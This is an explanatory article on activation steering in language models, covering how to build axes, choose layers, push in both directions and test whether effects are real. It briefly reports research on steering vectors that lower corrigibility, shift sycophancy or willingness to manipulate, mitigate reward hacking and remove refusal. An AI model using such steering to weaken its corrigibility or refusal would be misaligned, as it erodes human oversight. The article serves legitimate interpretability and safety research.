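# Steering a language model in both directions along an activation axis, and testing whether the effect is real

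## What it means to steer a model along an axis

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by changing numbers inside the model while it runs, without changing the prompt or the weights (the values fixed by training). The experimenter picks a direction in the space of the model's internal states that seems to correspond to a property of text, such as truthfulness or positive sentiment, and shifts the internal state along it. Shifting it one way should produce more of the property, and shifting it the other way should produce less. Researchers use the technique to control outputs and to test whether a direction they have found plays any part in the model's behaviour.

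### How a transformer produces text

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program then draws one token at random from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different answers even without steering. Each token also affects the probabilities of the tokens after it, so a slight change in one distribution can change the rest of the answer.

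Nearly all current language models are transformers. In the transformer chapter of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe how a single token passes through the network. It enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and goes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward network, which works on that token alone. Each of these computes an update from the token's vector and adds it back to the vector. The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last block, a matrix turns the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

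An activation is any value that a network computes from a particular input. Here it means the residual-stream vector for one token at one layer, written h. This vector has 4,096 entries in Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta used in much steering research, and 3,584 in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, according to Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*. Unlike the weights, which are the same for every prompt, activations differ with every token. The model's blocks already work by adding vectors to the stream, so an experimenter who adds another is using the same operation, and the later layers compute on the sum.

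### Why a property might be a direction

None of this guarantees that "truthful" corresponds to a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space. The idea that concepts might correspond to directions came from word embeddings, the fixed vectors that earlier systems assigned to words. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers noticed in 2013 that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman". If so, adding a single male-to-female vector to "king" should give a vector near "queen". The pattern was less consistent than this famous example suggests. One set of embeddings, GloVe, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one.

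The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea to whole networks. Its popular form, from 2022, holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses cats as an example. Different cats all produce activations that lie far along the directions for furriness and pointed ears, so those activations are in the same region of the space. Each activation has a position along thousands of such directions at once.

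Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version, such as transformers that represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak version has many supporting cases, including sentiment, refusal and truthfulness, but evidence for one feature in one model does not establish it for another feature or model. Whether a feature appears linear can also depend on how it is defined. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers reading the activations distinguished white stones from black with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" with 99% accuracy. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is definite only if it specifies the model, the place in the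 network, the feature and the data set.

The evidence on truthfulness is decent but incomplete. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers, or probes, to separate true answers from false ones, using 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each probe read the output of one attention head, a unit within an attention layer. The best probe classified 83.3% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A second probe, restricted to directions at right angles to the first, still beat chance, so no single direction held everything the model encoded about truth.

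A direction estimated from examples may also capture features other than the target. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) attributes this to superposition. Because models store many features in overlapping parts of the space, whatever tends to occur with the target in the examples can leak into the estimate. If the true answers in a data set are more hedged than the false ones, a "truthful" direction will be partly a hedging direction.

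A highly accurate probe shows that an activation contains information about a property, but only intervening on the activation can show that later layers use that information. Altering the activation may leave the property unchanged, just as warming a thermometer does nothing to a patient's fever.

### The axis, the projection and the push

An axis is a direction v in activation space, of length one, with a stated positive end: the end that stands for more truthful, say, or more positive in sentiment. The projection of an activation h on the axis is the dot product h · v, which one gets by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. It is a single number, and it gives the position of h along the axis. The push is then

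h' = h + αv

where α is a number that the experimenter chooses. Its sign sets the way the activation moves and its size sets how far. Since v has length one, the projection changes by exactly α.

For example, if h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the projection of h onto v is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

| α | h' | Projection on v |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | (1.8, −0.6) | 0.6 |
| 0 | (3.0, 1.0) | 2.6 |
| +2 | (4.2, 2.6) | 4.6 |

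The pushes at +2 and −2 move the activation equal distances in opposite directions along v. The projection on (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v, stays at 1.8 in all three rows. Likewise, in 4,096 dimensions, a push changes only the coordinate along the axis, not the 4,095 perpendicular to it.

The change to the activation is exactly proportional to α only at the layer where the experimenter adds the vector. Later blocks rescale the activation and pass it through non-linear functions, and the final softmax is also non-linear. Doubling α therefore may not double the effect on the text, and reversing its sign may not reverse the effect, so the experimenter has to measure whether it does.

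### Where the method came from

Researchers used arithmetic on internal vectors in image generation, where they found a direction for smiles, before they used it to steer language models. A 2020 method used a separate classifier to nudge a language model's activations toward a desired attribute. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) showed that a method needing much less computation could work. Its method, activation addition, runs the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one set of activations from the other, multiplies the difference by a coefficient, and adds the result to the model's activations while it continues a third text. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of continuations containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%. In the same year, Li and colleagues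 independently developed inference-time intervention, which shifts the activations of selected attention heads along directions associated with truthfulness. It raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA model, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA.

A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023, cited in later work as Rimsky and colleagues, 2024) averaged the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but with different answer letters, one matching the behaviour and one opposing it, so most of what the prompts shared cancelled out. The resulting vector was added to the residual stream at every token after the user's prompt, with a positive or negative multiplier. This is the most widely used form of the method.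 Raj (2026) applied it, with both signs, to seven behaviours in four models.

### Why push both ways

Li and colleagues allowed only positive values of α, which is sensible if the goal is truthful answers. But pushing only one way gives weak evidence about what a direction does, because any large enough disturbance makes a model perform worse. Panickssery and colleagues saw text quality fall as they raised the multiplier, and a model that writes worse text may well score lower on truthfulness, politeness, or almost anything else a judge rates. An experimenter who pushes toward "untruthful" and sees truthfulness drop therefore cannot tell whether the drop had anything to do with the axis.

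If steering lowers truthfulness at −α and raises it above the unsteered level at +α, general damage to the model is a poor explanation, because reversing the vector should not turn damage into improvement. We would expect this reversal if the later layers use position along the axis as information about the property.

Panickssery and colleagues' results for Llama 2 13B Chat contain both patterns. Each score is the average probability the model gave to the answer matching the behaviour, over 50 test questions per behaviour. Corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction from humans, scored 0.45 with the vector subtracted, 0.57 without steering and 0.83 with the vector added. Scores for five of the other six behaviours rose in the same order. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, scored 0.56 with the vector subtracted, 0.63 without steering and 0.60 with the vector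 added, so steering in either direction lowered the score. Testing only subtraction would have suggested that the sycophancy vector worked, because the score fell from 0.63 to 0.56.

Reversal does not completely rule out damage, because a model can tolerate a push in one direction and produce broken text under an equal push in the other. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) reports an example, using an axis that runs from small-scale to large-scale social roles. On 40 general prompts, the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 4.5 unsteered to 3.1 at α = −4 and rose to 4.9 at α = +4. These averages do not show that judges rated 42.5% of the outputs at −4 as degenerate, meaning broken text, against 2.5% at +4. With the broken outputs removed, the score at −4 was 3.0, so they do not account for the drop.

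### Telling an effect from noise

Steering effects also vary from prompt to prompt. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reviews evidence that a vector that works on average can have no effect on some prompts and the opposite of the intended effect on others. An average over a handful of prompts can therefore be positive by chance. Experimenters use a few standard quantities to judge how much chance could have contributed.

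In a constructed example, a model answers nine prompts, once unsteered and once steered, and a judge scores the truthfulness of each answer on a ten-point scale. The differences between the steered and unsteered scores (steered minus unsteered) are 2, 1, 0, 1, 3, −1, 1, 0 and 2, which average 1.

The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their mean. For the nine values here, we square each one's distance from the mean of 1, add the squares to get 12, divide by 8 (one less than the number of values, as is usual for a sample) and take the square root, which gives 1.22 points. The standard deviation of the projections can likewise serve as a unit for the push.

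The standard error measures how much the mean would vary if the experimenter repeated the experiment with new prompts of the same kind. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts, here 1.22 / 3 = 0.41. Using four times as many prompts would roughly halve it.

If we repeated an experiment many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean. For nine values, the interval is the mean plus or minus 2.31 standard errors, which here gives 0.06 to 1.94.

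The p-value, here 0.04, is the probability of getting a mean at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the push made no difference on average. It is often misread as the probability that the push made no difference.

Both the interval and the p-value assume that the nine differences are independent and roughly bell-shaped in distribution, and nine whole numbers are hardly enough to confirm that. Both also depend heavily on the one prompt that gained 3 points. If it had gained none, the mean would be 0.67, the interval would run from −0.10 to 1.44, and the p-value would be 0.08.

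Anyone who claims to have steered a model must answer three questions. The first is how far the push moved the activations. The coefficient α isn't enough to answer this, because researchers scale it differently. Turner and colleagues multiply the raw difference between two prompts by it, Raj multiplies a vector rescaled to a common length within each layer, and Li and colleagues use it to count standard deviations, so α = 2 is a different push in each case. The second question is what changed in the text, and whether anything changed besides the intended property. In *The Granularity Axis*, the push at −4 also made the answers much longer. The third is whether the change exceeds noise. Sycophancy in Llama 2 13B Chat fell by 0.03 when Panickssery and colleagues added the vector that should have raised it, and two averages over 50 questions cannot show whether that drop was real.

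## Choosing the axis, its positive end and the layer

An experimenter computes an axis from a model's activations on two contrasting sets of text: a positive set that shows the property, and a negative set that lacks it or shows its opposite. The activations must come from the same layer and the same kind of token position. Braun, for example, uses the multiple-choice pairs of contrastive activation addition and records the activation at the answer token. The experimenter can then derive a direction using averages, a classifier or principal component analysis. In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built versions of a single value-steering system using each of these methods.

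### The difference between means

The simplest method averages each set, subtracts one average from the other and rescales the result to length one:

v = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖

With paired examples, this is also the direction of the average paired difference, which contrastive activation addition uses. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) points out, however, that the method does not need pairs.

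Braun tested how many pairs are needed for a stable estimate, using 36 behaviours and Llama 2 7B Chat. The test used cosine similarity to compare vectors from random subsets with the vector from all 500 pairs. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after both are rescaled to length one, so 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. For most behaviours, the similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures are slightly inflated because the subsets were drawn from the same 500 pairs.

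Even a stable estimate of an axis depends on the prompts used to build it. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff et al., 2025) built vectors for the same behaviours from seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or a filled-in answer. The cosine similarity between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet their average steering effects were similar. It is therefore misleading to call a vector "the" corrigibility axis of a model without giving the prompts used to build it.

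### The weights of a linear probe

A linear probe gives each activation h a score w · h + b, and training adjusts the weights w so that positive examples score high and negative examples low. The score rises fastest along w, so w can serve as an axis.

A probe's direction usually differs from the difference between means, because a classifier also takes account of spread. In linear discriminant analysis, a close relative of the usual logistic probe, the direction is Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where Σ is the covariance of activations within each class. If two uncorrelated coordinates separate the means equally well but one has four times the variance, that coordinate gets a quarter of the weight. This helps classification, but the later layers may rely on both coordinates equally, so a direction that classifies better can be worse for steering. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), which derives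 directions from probes, mean differences and direct optimisation, also warns that a direction a probe can read may not be the best one for steering.

Some experimenters standardise activations before fitting the probe: they subtract each coordinate's mean m and divide by its standard deviation s. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) does so with means and standard deviations from the training set alone. The fitted weights then apply to the standardised activation z = (h − m)/s, whereas the push acts on h. Substituting for z, with division entry by entry, gives

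w · z + b = (w/s) · h + a constant

so the weights on the original activation are w/s, and the axis is

v = (w/s) / ‖w/s‖

For example, if w = (0.8, 0.6) and s = (4, 1), then w/s = (0.2, 0.6), which gives v = (0.32, 0.95) when scaled to unit length. Skipping the conversion would mean pushing along (0.8, 0.6), which is 35 degrees off. One can check the conversion by plotting h · v against the probe's scores. The points should lie exactly on a rising straight line.

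### The first principal component of paired differences

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. *Representation Engineering* (2023) applies it to the differences between paired activations and uses the first component as the axis.

Standard PCA subtracts the average before looking for variation, which here removes the average difference that the experimenter wants. Suppose four positive-minus-negative differences are (3, 2), (3, −2), (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0). Subtracting it leaves variation only in the second coordinate, so PCA returns (0, 1), at right angles to the difference between means. Reversing the sign of about half the differences prevents this, because their average is then close to zero. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 at random. *Controlling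 Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025), which builds an axis from slow to fast reasoning, takes half its pairs in each order. *EasySteer* (2025), a steering software framework, offers a variant that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, which also prevents the problem.

Once the average is zero, PCA finds the v that maximizes the average of (d · v)², where d is a paired difference. Replacing v with −v leaves every square unchanged, so a principal component has no inherent sign, and the software may return either end as positive.

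Because PCA squares the differences, it can also pick up large ones that have nothing to do with the property. If the second entries above were three times as large, PCA would return (0, 1) even after the reversals, while the difference between means would still be (3, 0), because the second entries cancel. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found this problem at layer 0 of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, where the first component of differences between words mainly tracked the difference in length between their last tokens. The difference between means is the safer default, though it too picks up any unrelated difference that consistently accompanies the property.

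### Fixing the positive end

The difference between means points toward the positive set by construction, and a probe's direction does too if the experimenter codes the positive class as 1. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so choosing its positive end requires a rule. *EasySteer* projects both sets onto v and reverses v if the positive set has the lower average projection.

This rule gives an answer even when v has nothing to do with the property, so the answer needs to be checked on held-out pairs, which were not used to compute v. The check measures how often the positive example in a pair has the higher projection onto v. A result of 52 out of 100 pairs is close to chance and leaves the sign undetermined, while 90 out of 100 would be enough to determine it. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* held out about 2,000 of its roughly 6,000 pairs for a check of this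 kind. The check is also worth running for the other two methods, because it can catch swapped labels.

Labels have to reflect what an answer means, not how it is worded. In Braun's data set on willingness to manipulate people, for example, a typical item asks whether the model would say it will communicate its true motives, so "No" shows the behaviour. If "Yes" showed the behaviour in every pair, the axis might mostly separate "Yes" from "No", and testing on held-out pairs with the same flaw would not reveal the problem.

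The experimenter also has to choose which end of the axis is positive before looking at any steered text. If they choose afterwards, by labeling whichever end raised the score "positive", even an axis that does nothing will appear to work. If the held-out activations clearly show which end is positive, but steering toward it moves the text the other way, the experimenter should report that result rather than flip the sign.

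### Choosing the layer

Each layer has its own activations and therefore its own axis. Steering near the middle of the network is common but can fail, as Billa (2026) shows in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*. Billa tested short completions such as "2 + 5 =" in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and divided the gain in the target token's probability by the disturbance to unrelated prompts. For arithmetic, this ratio was 0.84 at the recommended late layer and 0.094 at the middle layer. For sequences such as days of the week, it was 1.31 and zero, respectively. A refusal direction in another small model did work at the middle layer.

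Billa recommends choosing the layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to an earlier activation to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. For four of five kinds of task, steering at the layer where this prediction was most accurate worked nearly as well as steering at the best available layer. The method suits single-token answers, but it may not carry over to a property like sycophancy, which can be spread over a whole answer. Billa also steered only toward the target, not away from it.

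Raj, whose main subject is how much steering costs a model in other abilities, selects the layer by pushing both ways. The score B is the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, counting only the two options offered. The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute a vector at every layer from the construction examples.
2. On separate validation examples, measure B at doses of +1 and −1 at every layer, and find the layer where B(+1) − B(−1) is largest.
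3. Test the nine layers centred on that one at nine doses from −2 to +2.
4. At each of these layers, find G⁺, the largest rise above baseline under a positive dose, and G⁻, the largest fall below baseline under a negative dose. Choose the layer with the largest G⁺ + G⁻.

A constructed example shows how this works and where it can go wrong.

| Layer | G⁺ | G⁻ | Sum | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
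| 12 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 14 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

Layer 12 looks better than layer 14 if only positive doses are considered, but negative doses hardly work there. The sum of the two gains favours layer 14. However, a layer can still have the highest sum if its gain is large in only one direction, as at layer 16. An experimenter who needs an effect in both directions should also require both gains to be clearly above zero, or rank layers by the smaller gain. Either way, a baseline probability near its limit leaves little room for a gain. If the model already gives the matching answer a probability of 0.95, G⁺ cannot exceed 0.05. The difference between the two answers' logits (their scores before softmax) has no such ceiling.

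### What predicts whether an axis will steer

Running this search for many behaviours is expensive, so researchers have looked for signs in the activations themselves. Braun and colleagues proposed two, and Braun's later thesis tested them in more detail. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the individual paired differences and the steering vector. Separation is the discriminability index d′, the distance between the two classes' average projections in units of their spread:

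d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √((variance⁺ + variance⁻)/2)

Braun computed vectors from 250 pairs for each of the 36 behaviours and steered on 500 other prompts. Braun measured the effect as the change in the gap between the logits of the matching and opposing answers. Behaviours with higher agreement and higher d′ showed larger average effects and fewer prompts on which the gap moved the wrong way. The share of such prompts ranged from 3% to 50%.

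Part of the link between agreement and effect size may come from the length of the steering vectors. Braun added each vector without rescaling it, and individual differences that disagree partly cancel when averaged, which leaves a shorter vector. An average individual difference was about twice as long as the vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. The same multiplier therefore steered the less steerable behaviours more weakly. Vector length explains less of the result for prompts that moved the wrong way, since a longer vector mostly enlarges a change without reversing it. Repeating the comparison with vectors of equal length would settle whether length contributes to the link.

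*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extends the result to six newer models and 38 data sets. Its best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared distance between the class means divided by the total variance within the classes. Across layers and data sets, the correlation between this ratio and steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. In simulated activations with a known true direction, the ratio also correlated with how well the difference between means recovered that direction (rank correlation 0.91). Well-separated examples plausibly yield a more accurate axis, although the evidence is correlational.

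Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, reached the opposite conclusion. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 toward 50 behaviours, from personality traits to impersonations of Marie Curie, and found no relation between vector separation and steering success (R² = 0.002, p = 0.756). The correlation was −0.045, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.32 to 0.24. That whole interval is far below the correlations in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, so the small number of behaviours does not explain the different result.

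The measures, however, were different:

| Study | Measure of separation | Outcome | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun | Distance between classes along the axis, relative to spread | Change in logit gap from baseline | Positive, significant |
| *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* | Squared distance between class means, relative to variance | Slope of logit gap against dose | r = 0.69 to 0.82 |
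| Bas and Novak | Size of the difference, not relative to spread | Judged trait score of the steered text | r = −0.045 |

A raw distance can rank behaviours differently from d′. Class means 10 units apart with a spread of 10 give a d′ of 1, while means 4 units apart with a spread of 1 give a d′ of 4. Bas and Novak also don't make clear which distance they used. They describe it in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between the trait scores of the example texts. The second would not measure the geometry of the activations.

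They measured the trait score that GPT-4.1 gave the steered answers, not the change from the unsteered score. That score also depends on how much the model shows the trait without steering, so it can be high when steering adds nothing or low after a large gain. Strong steering also made the text much less coherent, which a logit gap between two fixed answers does not measure.

The two findings are compatible. Bas and Novak show that the raw size of the difference is a poor guide to the final trait score, and Braun shows that consistent, well-separated differences go with larger changes in multiple-choice answers. Bas and Novak's conclusion that separation metrics in general fail is too broad, because they did not test one that accounts for spread. But neither Braun nor *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* tested free-form text, so a high d′ is a reason to try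 an axis, but the axis still has to be tested by steering with it. A direct test would compute d′ and agreement for the 50 behaviours, steer equally far in both directions along each axis, and score the change from baseline.

### Why the examples that built an axis cannot test it

Suppose an experimenter draws 250 "positive" and 250 "negative" activations from the same normal distribution, with equal and independent variance in each of 4,096 dimensions. The two sample means will still differ slightly in every coordinate by chance, and v points along that difference. If the experimenter projects the same 500 activations onto v, d′ will be about √(2 × 4,096 / 250) = 5.7, which means the classes hardly overlap. On new activations, d′ would be near zero. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which reduces this false separation but doesn't eliminate it. With 100 equally variable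 directions, the same calculation gives 0.9.

A probe overfits even more easily. A linear classifier in 4,096 dimensions can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, whatever their labels. Braun's logistic probes left little overlap between the classes even for behaviours that steered badly, but Braun fitted the probes to 500 positive and 500 negative activations and then projected those same activations, so the clean separation is weak evidence that they would separate new ones. The d′ values along the difference between means also came from the construction examples and are probably too high. They can still be used to predict steering outcomes, because those outcomes were measured on other prompts.

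Choosing a layer uses up examples in the same way. Trying nine layers with eight nonzero doses gives 72 combinations, and the best one scores highest partly by luck, so its gain on the validation examples will tend to be larger than its gain on new ones. Raj therefore divided each behaviour's examples into three parts, for building the vector, choosing the settings and running the final test with those settings frozen. Sycophancy had 900, 300 and 300 examples, and corrigibility had only 204, 68 and 68. Both answers to a question have to go in the same part. Otherwise the test set contains questions that were used to build the axis, and a good result may not extend to new questions.

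## Applying the push while the model writes

After choosing an axis and a layer, the experimenter decides how to change the projection and at which tokens. The simplest method is to add αv at every token. Researchers also erase the projection, set it to a fixed value, keep it within a range or rotate the whole activation, and some apply the push at only one token.

### Operations on the projection

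Here p is the projection h · v. All of these operations except rotation add a multiple of v to h, and they differ in how that multiple depends on p. In the constructed example below, a token has p = 1.5 and the standard deviation σ of unsteered projections is 2, so a dose of 2σ is a push of 4.

| Operation | New activation | New projection | Result for p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add +2σ | h + 4v | p + 4 | 5.5 |
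| Add −2σ | h − 4v | p − 4 | −2.5 |
| Remove the component | h − (h · v)v | 0 | 0 |
| Set to a target c = 3 | h + (c − h · v)v | c | 3 |
| Reflect across a midpoint m = 2 | h + 2(m − h · v)v | 2m − p | 2.5 |
| Floor at τ = 2 | h + max(0, τ − h · v)v | the larger of p and τ | 2 |
| Ceiling at τ = 2 | h − max(0, h · v − τ)v | the smaller of p and τ | 1.5 |

Addition shifts every token's projection by the same amount, so it preserves the differences between tokens along the axis. Setting a target erases those differences because it gives every token the same projection. Removing the component is equivalent to setting a target of zero, which is not always neutral. If unsteered projections average 6 and σ is 2, removal pushes them by −3σ on average. The average unsteered projection is a better target for neutralising the axis without pushing against it.

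A floor and a ceiling used together keep the projection within a range, changing it only when it falls outside. Papers differ on what "cap" means. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which applies these operations to every token of a model's written reasoning, uses "cap" for an upper limit and "floor" for a lower one. The Assistant Axis study, described below, uses "cap" for a lower limit.

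### Rotation and the length of the activation

Adding a multiple of v usually changes the activation's length as well as its direction. Suppose the activation in the constructed case has length 10. The part perpendicular to v has length √(10² − 1.5²) = 9.89, and addition leaves that part unchanged. A push of +4 therefore increases the activation's length by 13%, to 11.3, while a push of −4 increases it by 2%, to 10.2. The increases differ because the activation already had a positive component along v.

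Rotation keeps the length constant and changes only the angle. If n is the unit vector along the perpendicular part of h, the rotated activation is

h' = ‖h‖ (γv + √(1 − γ²) n)

where γ is the desired cosine similarity with v. A positive γ places the activation on the positive side of the axis, and a negative one on the other side. Our token starts at a cosine of 0.15. Rotating it to γ = 0.3 gives a projection of 3, the same as the target operation, but shrinks the perpendicular part from 9.89 to 9.54. Another version turns every token by the same number of degrees, so each one's final cosine depends on where it started.

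Many activations have the same length and the same cosine with v, and the formula above gives the one nearest to h. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* that the nearest is not always the least harmful. Their method, COAST, penalises changes more heavily along directions in which ordinary activations are large. When plain addition steered Gemma-2-9B-IT successfully 30–40% of the time, the model's performance on other tasks fell by 10–20%. At equal success rates, the model was up to 20% more accurate with COAST than with addition.

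Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested whether constant length is desirable at all in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. They used seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four data sets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They found that the information about these concepts is in the direction of the activations. Probes trained on activations rescaled to length one did about as well as probes trained on the originals, while probes given only the length did little better than chance.

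The length of the activations still affected the quality of the text. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to a fixed γ, multiplied their length by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to a reference text. At γ = 0.7, the strongest setting, a multiplier of 1.2 gave the lowest perplexity in every data split. At high strengths, a modest increase in length reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 with little change in the steering effect. Since 1.2 was the largest multiplier they tried, the best value may be higher. They also used only one random seed and two splits per data set.

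Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that forcing a strong concept into a fixed length leaves less room for other information. In the constructed case, rotating to γ = 0.7 shrinks the perpendicular part by 28%. But multiplying the whole activation by 1.2 doesn't change the proportions, and most current models rescale the input to each block, so the next block receives nearly the same input with or without the multiplication. The multiplication does lengthen the running sum, so each later update is a smaller fraction of it. This may be why length matters, though their experiments do not test it.

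### Which operations have an opposite

An experiment that pushes in both directions needs an operation that can be reversed. Addition can be, since pushes of +α and −α cancel out from any starting point. Rotation by a fixed angle can be too, as long as the activation does not reach the axis. Aparin and Gaintseva's version stops rotating at the axis, so if an activation gets there before turning the full angle, turning it back by the full angle would overshoot its starting point.

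Rotating a token to γ and to −γ turns it by different angles unless it starts at right angles to v. A token at a cosine of 0.15 turns by 9 degrees to reach 0.3 and by 26 degrees to reach −0.3. Fixed targets have the same problem. Targets of 3 and 0 move a token at 1.5 by equal amounts in opposite directions, but they move a token at 5 down by 2 and 5, so the "positive" condition pushes that token in the negative direction.

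Removing the component along the axis has no opposite operation. Tokens with values of 1.5 and −4 both end at zero, and no operation on the result can tell them apart. Reflection undoes itself when repeated, but it has no positive and negative versions because it raises tokens below the midpoint and lowers those above it. A floor raises low values and a ceiling lowers high ones, so they act in opposite directions but on different tokens.

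Addition is therefore the natural choice for testing whether an effect reverses when the sign is flipped. The other operations suit different purposes, such as testing whether a behaviour depends on the component or keeping a deployed model within bounds.

### Which tokens to push

A model processes the whole prompt in one pass, then each new token as it is written. The probabilities for the first new token come from the final activation of the last prompt token. This makes it easy to misjudge which parts of the answer a push can affect.

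| Where the push acts | Positions | Does it affect the first new token? |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt token | 1 to 10 | Yes |
| Last prompt token only | 10 | Yes |
| Every generated token | 11 onward | No |
| Short span of three | 10 to 12 | Yes |
| Every token | 1 onward | Yes |

Pushing "every generated token" leaves the first word of the answer unsteered, unless the software counts the last prompt token as part of the answer. Such a push would not affect a one-letter answer.

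The best position for the push may depend on which token the axis was taken from. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) found that, for most data sets, steering worked best at the same kind of token the vector was taken from. In a chat model, this can be the line break after the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

### How the push carries forward

A push at one token can affect later tokens that receive no push themselves. Attention is one route. In each attention layer, the model computes a key and a value from every token's activation. The current token supplies a query q, and each attention head returns a weighted average of the values, in which token j has a weight proportional to

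exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

where kⱼ is the key of token j and d is the number of entries in a key. Leaving aside the rescaling at the start of each block, a push of αv changes the key by αW_K v and the value by αW_V v, where W_K and W_V are the matrices that produce them. The push therefore alters both how much attention later tokens pay to token j and what they receive from it.

Models cache these keys and values to avoid recomputing them for every new token. Pushing a token's activation after block 20 changes its cached entries from block 21 onward, but not those for blocks 1 to 20. The model then uses the changed entries when processing every later token, for as long as the cache lasts.

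The push can also affect later words through the text itself. If it turns the first word of an answer into "Sorry", that word becomes part of the model's input and affects every block, even if the experimenter stops pushing and clears the cache.

*KV-Cache Patching* (2026) provides evidence that cached states can carry behaviour. It gave models keys and values that they had not computed themselves, and some behaviours learned in fine-tuning transferred with the cache. The most influential positions were the system prompt, the markers of the chat format and the last prompt token. The study concerns fine-tuning, so it does not establish how much of a steering effect passes through the cache.

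The following loop generates one answer. The function delta gives the amount to add along v: α for addition, −p for removal, c − p for a target, and zero for the baseline.

```
generate(prompt, v, layer, positions, delta, max_new, seed):
    set the random seed
    cache = empty
    text  = prompt
    new   = prompt                  # tokens not yet processed
    repeat up to max_new times:
        h = embeddings of new
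        for b = 1 to number of blocks:
            h = block(b, h, cache[b])      # reads and extends cache
            if b == layer:
                for each token t in new:
                    if position(t) is in positions:
                        p    = dot(h[t], v)
                        h[t] = h[t] + delta(p) * v
        next = sample(softmax(output_matrix * h[last]))
        append next to text
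        if next ends the answer: stop
        new = [next]
    return text
```

The cache must start empty for every dose, because serving software often reuses the cache of a prompt it has already processed. Reusing a cache from a steered run carries part of the push into the baseline, and reusing one from an unsteered run skips any push on the prompt tokens. Two checks catch most such errors. A dose of zero should reproduce the unmodified model's output, and the projection logged just after an addition should exceed the one logged just before it by exactly α.

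### Pushing only the first few tokens

If the cache and the text carry a push forward, repeating the push at every token may be unnecessary. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested this with prefix steering, which starts at the last prompt token, continues for k positions and then stops. They compared k = 1 and k = 5 with steering throughout the answer, using both addition and COAST. They tested two Qwen3 models and two OLMo 3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, on five tasks: refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness, and two formats for the final answer to a mathematics problem.

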